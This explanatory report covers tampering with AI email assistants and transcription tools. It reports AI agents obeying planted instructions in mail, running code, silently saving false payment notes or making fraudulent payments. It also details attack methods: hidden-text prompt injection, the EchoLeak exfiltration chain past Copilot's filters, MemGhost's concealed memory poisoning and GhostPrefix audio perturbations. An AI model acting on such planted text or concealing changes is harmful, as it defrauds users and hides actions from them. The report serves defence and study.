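# Content tampering and adversarial attacks on AI-mediated communication, and anomaly monitoring as a defence

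## What is an AI-mediated communication system, and where can its content be altered?

In AI-mediated communication, an AI system (the mediator) writes, changes, summarises, translates or sends messages between a sender and a recipient on someone's behalf. Examples include an email assistant that condenses a long thread and a translation tool in a chat window. The recipient often acts on what the mediator produces without opening the original, so anyone who can change what the mediator reads, stores or returns can change what the recipient does. Content tampering is an unauthorised change to a message, to the mediator's stored notes or to its output. One defence is anomaly monitoring, in which software flags content or behaviour that departs from a learned or specified baseline of normal activity.

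### From suggested replies to sent mail

The usual definition of AI-mediated communication comes from communication research. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent works on behalf of one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to reach that person's goals. They sorted such systems by how much the AI changes (from correcting spelling to writing a whole message), the medium, the goal it optimises for, how far it acts without the sender's supervision, and whether it works for the sender or the receiver. They excluded conversations with a bot that doesn't represent another person, such as Siri, and algorithms that only rank or filter, such as those behind a news feed.

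Researchers still use this definition. For example, *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) applies it to teachers' feedback and messages to parents. *IMAGINE* (2022) objects that it covers only the making of messages and neglects their reception. This criticism is slightly harsh, since the original does list receiver-side tools, but most products of the time did help people write. The receiving side matters at least as much for security, because that is where a stranger's text reaches the mediator. The definition also needs to be broadened to cover AI agents, programs in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. What used to be one email between two people may now include several messages between two agents.

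Current products help users both read and write messages. In January 2026, Google announced in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* features that summarise long threads, answer questions about the whole inbox, and suggest replies that imitate the user's style. It was also testing an inbox view that picks out urgent items and important contacts, partly by inferring relationships from message content. The user still decides whether to send a suggested reply.

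Anthropic's assistant Claude can also search and read a Gmail account and send, reply to and forward mail, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. By default, it asks for approval before sending each message. In Auto mode, it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". Digital Trends' *Claude can now reply to and send Gmail messages on your behalf* notes that a user can fix a bad draft in the compose window, but not after it has been sent.

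When the feature appeared, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), listed it as a potential risk and noted that nobody had reported an incident. In September 2026, Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* advised users to keep approval on and named hidden instructions in incoming mail as the most serious danger. The advice is good but limited, because approval comes after the assistant has read the mail, and a person who approves a payment based on the assistant's own summary has checked very little.

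### An invoice on its way to payment

Suppose a flour mill emails a bakery an invoice for £4,200 with the mill's bank details. The bakery's mail server stores the message. Later the bookkeeper asks the bakery's AI assistant what the bakery owes this week, and the assistant's software fetches the email and builds the model's context, which is all the text the model processes at once. According to *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026), the software usually combines the user's prompt, the conversation history, earlier tool calls and their results. The bakery's software also adds notes that the assistant saved earlier, such as the mill's usual account number.

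The software sends this context to a model provider, and the answer comes back along the response path. The answer contains a one-sentence summary for the bookkeeper and may also contain an action field, which is a structured instruction for software. Here the instruction is to pay £4,200 to a given account. Either the bookkeeper reads the summary and pays, or a second agent with access to the bank follows the instruction and pays by itself. The account number can be altered at four places along this route.

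**The incoming message** is the easiest place to attack, since a stranger needs only the bakery's email address. An impostor can send a false invoice from an address that resembles the mill's. Someone who has broken into the mill's mailbox can change the bank details on a real invoice before it goes out, and an administrator of either mail server could do much the same. An attacker can also add text that the assistant follows as an instruction, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists emails, calendar events, web pages and desktop notifications among the carriers of such text. If the attacker wrote the whole email, the tampering happens when it corrupts the summary, since the email itself was never altered.

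**The mediator's stored notes.** An employee, malware on the server or another application that shares the database can replace the mill's account number if they have write access to the store. An outsider without that access may still succeed by sending an email that leads the assistant to save the false number itself. Either way, even if the bookkeeper deletes the suspicious email in March, the assistant will still pair April's genuine invoice with the wrong account. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the broader class of attack as database poisoning, which means corrupting information that an AI system relies on.

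**The response path.** In this attack, the email is genuine, the notes are correct and the model produces the right answer, but the attacker changes the account number afterwards. To do this, the attacker needs access to the traffic where it is readable. Malware on the bookkeeper's computer could provide that access, as could a gateway that the company runs for its own staff or a relay, which is a service that forwards traffic between the user's software and the model provider and can read it in plain text. An outsider who only taps the network cable is in a much weaker position. Scanning the bakery's incoming mail will not reveal this attack, because nothing is wrong with the mail.

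**Messages between agents.** If one agent summarises and another pays, the channel's operator or anyone who controls the summarising agent could also rewrite the message between them. The mill may also run its own billing agent, which the bakery cannot inspect. An attacker without this access can still try to influence an agent earlier in the chain, possibly by email. Bengio and colleagues observe that errors can spread and grow as agents interact. They are writing about malfunctions, but deliberate falsehoods can spread the same way.

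Content tampering leaves the model as its developer built it, and an attacker needs no access to training. Bengio and colleagues use "tampering" differently, to mean interference with the development of an AI system that alters its behaviour once in use, for example by training in a backdoor (a hidden trigger for particular behaviour). They add that nobody has established how feasible such interference is in practice.

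### Integrity, authenticity and confidentiality

Security engineers distinguish three properties that people often conflate when they call a message "secure". Integrity means nobody has changed the content without authority since its author produced it. Authenticity means the content comes from the person or organisation it appears to come from. Confidentiality means only the intended parties can read it.

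Confidentiality, integrity and authenticity can each fail while the others hold. If a thief copies the mill's invoice and forwards it unchanged, confidentiality is lost, but the bakery still pays the right account. If an impostor writes a false invoice and it arrives unaltered, it has integrity but is not authentic. If a relay replaces the account number in the assistant's answer, integrity fails even though the answer came from the provider. None of the three guarantees that a message is true, since the mill may send an authentic, unaltered, private invoice for flour it never delivered.

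A mediator makes integrity harder to define. Software can check that two copies of an email match character for character, but a summary is supposed to differ from the email. The bakery has authorised the assistant to drop sentences and rephrase the rest, so a character-by-character comparison cannot distinguish a fair summary from one in which an attacker has changed the sum.

Encryption in transit protects a message on one hop, from one machine to the next. It keeps outsiders from reading the text on that hop, and modern protocols also let the receiving machine detect changes made on the way. The receiving machine then decrypts the text because it has to work with it. For example, Anthropic's help page for its Google connectors says that data is "encrypted at rest and in transit", and also that Claude reads the mail and Anthropic stores the retrieved data on its servers. If the receiving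 machine belongs to a dishonest relay, the relay can alter an account number in the message, encrypt the new version and pass it on. Encryption on the next hop will not reveal the change, because it protects whatever text the relay sends.

End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the final recipient hold the keys, would shut out such a party. It would also stop any mediator from reading the message, and therefore from summarising it. A user who wants a summary has to let the mediator decrypt the message, and then depends on the mediator and every other party allowed to decrypt it.

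### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Indirect prompt injection is possible because language models process commands and documents in the same way. The model's software turns the bookkeeper's question and the mill's email into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention then computes how much the tokens should influence one another. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that every token in the context passes through this same mechanism, whether it belongs to a command, a document or background material.

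Developers mark the parts of the model's input with delimiters and with labels for the user's request and the retrieved document. The labels are also tokens, and the model's tendency to respect them comes from training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markers as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites attacks that got models to follow planted instructions despite training on separators. Some of these attacks were carried out without access to the model's internals.

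Engineers have fixed this fault in earlier systems. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the exchange by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how Signaling System 7, a standard by the 1980s, ended this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine then cannot interpret the input as an instruction.

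In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers not to rely on the similarity between the two attacks, because current language models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

The old remedy does not work here, partly because an invoice is itself a request to pay a set sum to a named account by a due date. An agent whose job is to pay invoices cannot ignore every request in the mail it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a finer policy would have to find the new instructions inside the data and then decide which of them to follow. That decision cannot be made from punctuation, because it depends on what the instructions mean and who has authority over what.

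It is not yet known whether the problem is permanent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same numerical space without enforced separation. Even if the proof is sound, it doesn't rule out making attacks rare, and an attack that works once in a million attempts is a much smaller problem than one that works every third time. The proof also doesn't cover other designs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* suggests typed regions within the context, blocks of data that the system cannot execute, and policy engines outside the model that decide which content may authorise an action. A policy engine looks the most practical for the bakery, because payment software can refuse an unknown account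 whatever the model has concluded. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats separation inside the context as a research goal, "if attainable".

### How to read a claim about detection

If a model cannot reliably distinguish planted instructions from legitimate text, a second system can look for signs of an attack. Two rates describe how well this detector works: the detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. For example, a hypothetical detector that flags 18 of 20 altered invoices and 10 of 1,000 unaltered ones has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

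Neither figure is useful alone. A detector that flags every invoice has a detection rate of 100%, but it is useless because it also flags every genuine one. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm above some threshold, so lowering the threshold usually catches more attacks but also stops more genuine mail. Even with both rates, the bookkeeper can't work out how likely a given alarm is to be real without knowing how rare attacks are in the bakery's mail.

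Both rates also depend on who is attacking. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or probes it, and adjusts the attack until it gets through. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) proposes adding a few special tokens to a model's input. It assumes an adaptive attacker who knows the user's instruction, the prompt format and even the numerical values of the defensive tokens, but cannot change them. A test that replays last year's attacks assumes a much less capable attacker. A detector could catch 90% of those attacks and still miss nearly everything from someone who spent an afternoon testing messages against it.

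## How can an incoming message take over an AI assistant?

An attacker can take over an AI assistant by emailing its owner, and the attack sometimes works before the owner opens the email. Researchers have used this form of indirect prompt injection to falsify summaries, extract company files and plant false notes in an assistant's memory. Criminals have also begun to hide instructions in phishing emails, although most published examples target spam filters rather than assistants.

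### From the inbox to the damage

Suppose a fraudster wants the bakery to pay the flour mill's next invoice into the wrong account. They first have to get an email into the bookkeeper's inbox. Spam filters look for signs of fraud, and mail servers check whether the sending machine has permission to use the domain in the sender's address. A fraudster who registers their own domain and sets it up properly will pass this check.

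Next, the assistant's software has to put the email into the model's context, because the planted text has no effect before then. The software does this when the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the day's mail, when a search for "flour mill" returns the email, or when the assistant checks the inbox on a schedule.

For the attack to work, the model then has to follow the instructions in the message. It can follow them because it has no firm boundary between instructions and data, but it often doesn't. Developers train models to ignore instructions in retrieved documents, and an email that works on one model may fail on another. Most published success rates measure how often models follow the attacker's instructions.

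The result then depends on the assistant's permissions. An assistant that can only read mail can still produce a false summary, which the bookkeeper then acts on. In 2025, researchers demonstrated this against Google's Gemini with text hidden in Gmail by making it white or setting its font size to zero. Arete describes how Gemini still read the text and followed it when the recipient asked for a summary. IT Brew reports that the trick could produce a false security alert. Such an alert may well convince people who would distrust a phishing email, since it seems to come from Google's own assistant.

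Forcepoint X-Labs, a security research group, tested invoices containing hidden instructions. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Email Summarizers Vulnerable to Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks*, all of its tests produced altered summaries, including inflated amounts and wrong dates. Because these were controlled tests, they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on mail that must first pass a spam filter.

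A message can trigger an unauthorised action only if the assistant can do more than write. Salt Labs, another group of security researchers, tested Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. Manus flagged the first hidden instruction they sent, but TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes them as saying that Manus had been trying to follow the instruction when a security mechanism interrupted it. They then disguised a harmless piece of code in another email. Manus decoded the code, ran it on a server and warned the user afterwards. A warning that late would have been little use if the action had been a bank transfer. The developer has since fixed the flaw.

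A false note, such as a wrong account number for the mill, may do no harm until weeks later. By then the bookkeeper has no obvious reason to connect the payment with an old email.

### What the recipient sees and what the model reads

Most emails contain HTML, the markup language of web pages, which can hide text. A mail program leaves hidden text out of the message it displays, but an assistant's software may pass all the text to the model. The model can then read text that the recipient doesn't see.

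The simplest way to exploit this is styling, as in the Gemini demonstration. A sender can also put text into HTML comments, which are programmers' notes that mail programs never display. Many emails also contain a second version in plain text for programs that can't show HTML. Daniel Rapp told IEEE Spectrum that in some recent attacks the two versions are "completely different". The recipient sees the HTML, and the injection is in the plain text.

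Other methods use unusual characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character on a computer a number, includes zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and a mostly abandoned set of invisible "tag" characters that mirrors the ordinary alphabet. Microsoft (2026) explains that a sender can use these characters to write a message that people can't see but that software with access to the raw text can decode. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email security company Barracuda also lists Base64, a standard way of encoding data whose output looks to a person like a string of random letters.

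Harmless emails can also contain hidden characters. Microsoft's first detector for tag characters kept catching harmless emails with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, because Unicode encodes those three emojis with tag characters. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining hits came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing messages that contained tag characters.

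An attacker can also leave the text visible and word it as an ordinary request. Software that only strips out hidden text will miss it. The best-documented attack on a commercial assistant used this kind of wording.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract confidential data from it by sending one email to an employee of the target company. They called the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*, mostly from Aim Labs' account.

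The email had to get past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection. Aim Labs worded the instructions as a routine business request to the employee, and the classifier did not flag them. The email also included a request not to mention it, so that Copilot would not cite it as a source.

The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot about something confidential, such as a current project. Copilot's software then searched the employee's mail and files and put the attacker's email into the same context as the internal documents. The model followed the instructions planted in the email and picked out the most sensitive details in that context.

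Copilot could not send email by itself, so the researchers used its answer to get the data out. The planted text led Copilot to include a web link with the stolen details in the address. Microsoft's filter was supposed to remove external links from answers, but it recognised only the usual link notation. It missed the variant Aim Labs used, which places the address apart from the link text. At this stage the employee would still have had to click the link.

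The researchers used an image to remove the need for a click. A chat window loads images automatically by sending each image's full address to a server. If the address contains stolen details, the server's owner receives them.

The remaining safeguard was Copilot's content security policy, which lists the sites from which the chat window may load material. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. Aim Labs sent the image request through that service, which passed the data to the attacker. The employee might have noticed only what looked like a broken image.

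The link filter and the content security policy failed because of fairly ordinary software faults, which engineers can find and fix. The classifier is harder to fix because it had to determine from meaning alone whether a polite request was an attack. Reddy and Gujral argue that a hard separation between outside mail and internal documents could have stopped EchoLeak, but their example only puts tags around the outside text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. Like other delimiters, these tags would make the attack harder but not impossible.

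Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft privately. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it on June 11. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The term fits the product, which thousands of businesses were using, but Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer.

### MemGhost and the false note

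EchoLeak extracted data only when an employee asked a question. An attacker who can write to an assistant's memory may influence it for much longer. The Hacker News reports that in 2024 the researcher Johann Rehberger used web content to plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, which made it keep leaking a user's data in later chats. OpenAI closed the leak, but ChatGPT could still save memories from untrusted content.

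Rehberger did this by hand. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) presented MemGhost, a program that writes the malicious email automatically. The paper assumes an attacker who sends only one email and can't question the assistant or see how it reacts. The attack succeeds if the assistant saves the false note, gives no sign of this in its visible reply, and behaves differently in a later session because of the note. One false note stated that the user's daily limit on Zelle, a payment service, had risen to $10,000.

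To train MemGhost, the researchers built an imitation of a personal assistant with an inbox, files and a memory. A small language model wrote emails for the imitation assistant to process, and a second model scored the quality of the note the assistant saved and how well its reply concealed that note. The researchers added a small constant to the concealment score, then multiplied the two scores. An email that planted no note therefore scored zero, however discreet the reply, while one that planted a note still scored a little if the reply revealed it. In early attempts the reply usually did reveal the note, so without the constant the small model would have had nothing to learn from. After training, it could write an email for a new false note in a single attempt.

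The researchers tested MemGhost on WhisperBench, a set of 108 cases they built. Each case has an inbox of harmless emails plus one malicious one, a false note to plant, and a question to ask in a later session. They trained MemGhost on 52 cases and kept 56 for the test. Each test ran in two modes. In foreground mode, a user asks the assistant to check the mail and reads its reply. In background mode, the assistant checks the mail on a schedule and often sends the user no message.

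In background mode, MemGhost succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running on GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 40 (71.4%) against an assistant that the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In foreground mode, the rates were lower, at 75.0% and 48.2%. MemGhost also worked on two other assistants in background mode, with rates of 80.4% and 82.1%, although the researchers had trained it only against their imitation of an assistant.

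Cruder emails, which simply told the assistant to save the note and keep quiet, never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. (Against Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheaper model, the plainest version succeeded in 78.6% of cases in background mode.) So a model that resists every familiar attack may still fail against an attacker who has trained for the task.

In another test, a cautious user told the assistant to report what it had checked and done. The attack's rate of complete success against OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, or one case in 56. The assistant still saved the false note in 67.9% of cases, but its report nearly always revealed the attack. Against Sonnet 4.6, the attack still succeeded in 23.2% of cases. Asking for a report is easy and seems well worth doing, but in background mode no user is present to ask for one.

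The rates are higher than they would be for an arbitrary lie because of how the researchers selected their cases. They started with 200 candidates, put each false note directly into OpenClaw's memory, and kept only the cases in which the note changed OpenClaw's behaviour. The results therefore show how often an email can plant a note that is already known to work. The paper is also a rather hurried preprint, and a sentence in its limitations section still ends in the placeholder "xxx".

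A larger limit is that every run begins with the malicious email already in the inbox, so the study did not test spam filters, sender authentication or corporate mail gateways. Zhang and colleagues reply that sender authentication only establishes whether a message may use a domain, and that attackers can send from compromised accounts or their own domains. This is a good answer for authentication but a weaker one for spam filters, which examine content.

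The team has since tested the attack with real email delivery. On July 16, Yechao Zhang told The Hacker News that they had sent the emails from an ordinary Gmail account to another that they had connected to OpenClaw. Some went to spam, but in more than half of the cases OpenClaw still saved the note without notifying the user. This result is not in the paper and covers only one mail provider, and Zhang gave no figure for how often the notes affected later sessions. Still, it suggests that ordinary spam filtering would not stop the attack.

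OpenClaw objected to how the researchers had set up its software. In its security guidance, it advises users to send untrusted mail through a separate reader agent, which has no access to memory, files or system commands and passes only a summary to the main assistant. The study did not test this arrangement. The separate agent would probably help, at least for people who read the guidance, although a summary can still carry a false account number. OpenClaw also pointed to a public challenge in which thousands of injection emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The challenge tested data theft, so it doesn't show how the same agent would handle a false note.

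### Injections in real phishing mail

Researchers wrote the emails in all these tests. In real phishing mail, most hidden text so far has targeted the software that decides whether to deliver the message. For example, SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that a fake Booking.com invoice sent on September 6, 2025, contained hidden text that included instructions for any language model to classify the email as benign.

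The hidden text often contains no instructions. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two phishing emails that contained harmless filler. One hid the small print of an Adidas newsletter in a zero-size font, and the other a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The senders hoped the filler would make an AI filter rate the whole email as harmless. Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection, but most researchers reserve that term for text that a model follows as an instruction.

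Bertiger and Wescott write that they seldom see the kind of injection that makes headlines, and put it at "less than 1%". Sublime's own filter caught both of their examples. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen cases of the filler technique in one week, and added, "We did not see it work." This admission is fairly credible because Sublime sells protection against such emails. It doesn't show that the technique fails elsewhere, because a company can't easily see what gets past other companies' filters.

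A month later, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a Sublime case closer to the researchers' demonstrations. The emails were part of a real campaign to steal passwords. Below the visible message, the attackers had added text that imitated web browser data, which Scholten and Filar concluded was meant to confuse AI security scanners. Sublime caught these emails too.

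The amount of hidden text is a poor guide to the number of attacks on AI assistants. Microsoft's detector for invisible tag characters flagged roughly 21,000 emails on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Researchers know these characters mainly as a means of attacking AI assistants, but when Microsoft examined a sample of the emails, it found no instructions to any AI. The senders were advertising dubious business loans and had placed the characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes a similar use of hidden filler in over a million retail-themed phishing emails.

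In October 2026, Barracuda described phishing mail that did target assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the research describes an email that looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an attack almost identical to the one on the bakery, in which an invoice email carried a hidden instruction to add a false priority item to the summary, announcing new payment details for a supplier.

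Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions no victim. Later that month, Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* listed a new report of an invoice-fraud campaign with injections aimed at email agents. The two reports came within three weeks of each other, from companies that sell email security and benefit when customers worry about new threats. Such campaigns are still plausible, because attackers have more to gain as more people let assistants read their mail.

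*Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026), by the security company Darktrace, puts the number of confirmed victims at a handful. The true number may be higher, because a false summary leaves little evidence. A bookkeeper who has paid the wrong account will probably report ordinary invoice fraud, and an investigator may never look for hidden text in the email.

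Criminals have also tried the technique on the web. The security company Zscaler found two campaigns that hid instructions in web pages, then tested the pages on its own agent with 26 different models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that four of the models made the fraudulent payment that one page demanded. The other page impersonated a cryptocurrency service and fooled two models, but neither was fooled when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site for comparison. Keeping the mill's real account number on file might protect an email assistant in the same way, provided nobody has tampered with the file.

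### How often current models follow planted instructions

AI developers publish test results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has some of the lowest success rates for prompt injection so far. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. A broader test from the security company Gray Swan had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. TechFeed reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

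OpenAI reports robustness, where a higher number is better. Its October 7 figure for GPT-6 Sol was 97.13%, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If the remaining 2.87% were successful attacks, the rate would be about 14 times that of Opus 5 for a single attempt. The result depends heavily on which attacks a company chooses and how many attempts it allows, so this doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is less safe.

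Anthropic's own figures show how much attack success rates depend on the test. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 8.0% of the time with no safeguards beyond the model itself. The newer Opus 4.8 had a rate of 31.5% per attempt in a browser without safeguards, according to VentureBeat's report on its May 2026 system card. The rate probably rose because Anthropic had started to use stronger attacks, not because the model was more vulnerable, since within the Opus 4.8 table the rate fell from one generation of models to the next.

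With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.5%. The safeguards are part of the software around the model, so a business that connects a model to its mail through its own software may not have them. In that case, the lower figure doesn't apply.

An attack's success also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, the same kind of attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The lower measured rate suggests that the attack works quickly on some tasks and fails on others however often an attacker tries it.

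In December 2026, Gray Swan gave different developers' models the same test, so their results can be compared fairly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, being compromised within 15 attacks in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was compromised in 94.3% of cases. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan developed some of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, whose model did worst, so favouritism seems unlikely. The bakery's choice of model could matter more than any other decision about its assistant.

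Low rates also call for caution because a model may do well on old attacks and badly on new ones. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and services such as email. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledged that the company's latest models scored too well on the commonly used tests for those tests to reveal much, so the company had trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. MemGhost shows why this is necessary. Its fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5.4, but its trained attacker nearly always succeeded in background mode. Newer models may resist MemGhost better, but their rates on other tests can't show whether they do.

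Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who sends mail in bulk. At 0.2% per attempt, an email sent to 10,000 assistants would take over about 20 of them. The real number could be lower because spam filters would stop some emails, or higher because 0.2% is an average over many attacks and a sensible attacker would send only the most effective one.

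## How can altered speech, text or video mislead the AI that processes it?

An attacker can also mislead a mediator without giving it any instructions. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to speech, text or images that makes the model misread them. People in a meeting might hear a phone's notification tone while the transcription software writes down a sentence that nobody spoke. Researchers have done this with a loudspeaker in a real room, though they needed a copy of the speech recognition model. In a related attack on phone calls, an intermediary replaces a spoken detail to deceive the person on the other end rather than a model.

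### How an attacker computes the change

Suppose a speech recogniser f turns a recording x into a transcript f(x). A digital recording is a long list of numbers, and the attacker wants to add a second list, δ, so that the recogniser produces a transcript y of the attacker's choice. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, write the usual form of this problem as:

minimise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

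L is the loss, a number that shrinks as the transcript gets closer to y. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the recording, and ε is the limit on that change. An attacker who only wants to spoil the transcript can instead maximise the loss against the correct one.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can solve this by gradual correction. Software calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the recording would reduce the loss. It then nudges each number in that direction, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. Without a copy, the attacker can compute δ on a public model and hope that it also works on the target. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) takes this approach.

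The limit ε is a poor measure of what a person will notice, because human hearing responds to a sound's energy. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, therefore limit the signal-to-noise ratio, setting it at 20 decibels, so that the speech has 100 times as much energy as the added noise. According to *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), people can still usually hear attacks designed to work through a loudspeaker, and making them harder to hear takes far more computation.

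A perturbation makes a model misread content, whereas prompt injection relies on the model reading planted text correctly and then following it. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents therefore doesn't protect it from perturbations, and even a dictation program that can't follow instructions is vulnerable to them.

### Speech recognition and live transcription

In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published the founding study of targeted attacks on speech recognition. They computed noise that, when added to a recording, made a recogniser produce a transcript of their choice. Liu and colleagues explain that such early attacks needed the whole recording in advance and noise that lined up with it exactly. Carlini and Wagner's attack also didn't work over the air, meaning when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

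GhostPrefix is a sound about one second long that comes before the speech. Liu and colleagues optimised it over many recordings, so the same sound works whoever speaks next and whatever they say. It exploits how many current recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper, write a transcript one token at a time, with each token depending on the earlier ones. The first second of sound therefore strongly influences how the transcript begins. To replace the whole transcript, the sound makes the recogniser write the attacker's sentence and then the token that marks the end, so it stops without transcribing the real speech.

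The researchers prepared the sound for real rooms by distorting it during training with recorded room echoes, random filtering and background noise, and by adding up to two seconds of silence on either side. They also started from a notification tone or a car horn and kept the result close to the original.

When the researchers fed audio files directly to 13 open models, the sound planted a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript in 97.6% of cases on average. It replaced the whole transcript in 93.4% of cases on the eight models they tested for this. When they played the sound over the air in an office, a flat and a car, the averages were 91.5% for planting a phrase and 89.5% for replacing the transcript, though they tested only three models this way. The sound also worked during live conversation between people whose voices the researchers had not used in training.

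These rates are impressive, but in the indoor tests the loudspeaker stood only 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop, or 10 centimetres when the aim was to replace the whole transcript. In most meetings, somebody would notice a loudspeaker that close. The disguise was also imperfect, as listeners rated the sounds between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for genuine background sounds. Still, listeners who notice an odd chime have little reason to connect it with an error in the minutes.

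Such an error can spread to other software. The researchers played a recorded meeting to Meetily, an open-source note-taking tool, with the attack sound just before the end. The transcript then included a planted sentence cancelling next week's meeting, and Meetily's summary repeated it. In another demonstration, the planted phrase was an instruction to answer wrongly, and a voice assistant answered that the capital of the United States was Albuquerque. A perturbation can therefore also deliver a prompt injection.

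Zoom's transcript of the same conversation with the voice assistant did not contain the planted phrase. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people wouldn't hear the phrase either, but Zoom's software is a poor substitute for a human listener. More likely, the sound worked only on the recogniser for which they had computed it. A defence could therefore be to run two recognisers of different designs and reject the transcript if they disagree. Liu and colleagues propose a version of this but don't report testing it.

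They also did not test commercial services. Computing the sound requires full knowledge of the model, which is less of an obstacle when a product uses an open model, as both the note-taking tool and the voice assistant did.

Xie and colleagues attacked live transcription with noise computed while the person is speaking. Their program records and transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech, and a language model predicts what the speaker will say next. The program then generates three seconds of noise to add to the speech that follows. In the strongest result, the noise raised the word error rate from 2% to 35.6%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

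However, that result assumes that the program runs instantly, when it actually took about 0.6 seconds on average. When the researchers allowed for a delay of half a second or a second, the error rate was between 11.3% and 21.2%. It averaged about 18% across those settings, compared with 13% for a single fixed noise computed in advance, so most of the damage doesn't require any prediction. In most settings, the attack also did better with the language model's guess than with a transcript of what the speaker actually said next, so the predictions don't seem to help by being accurate.

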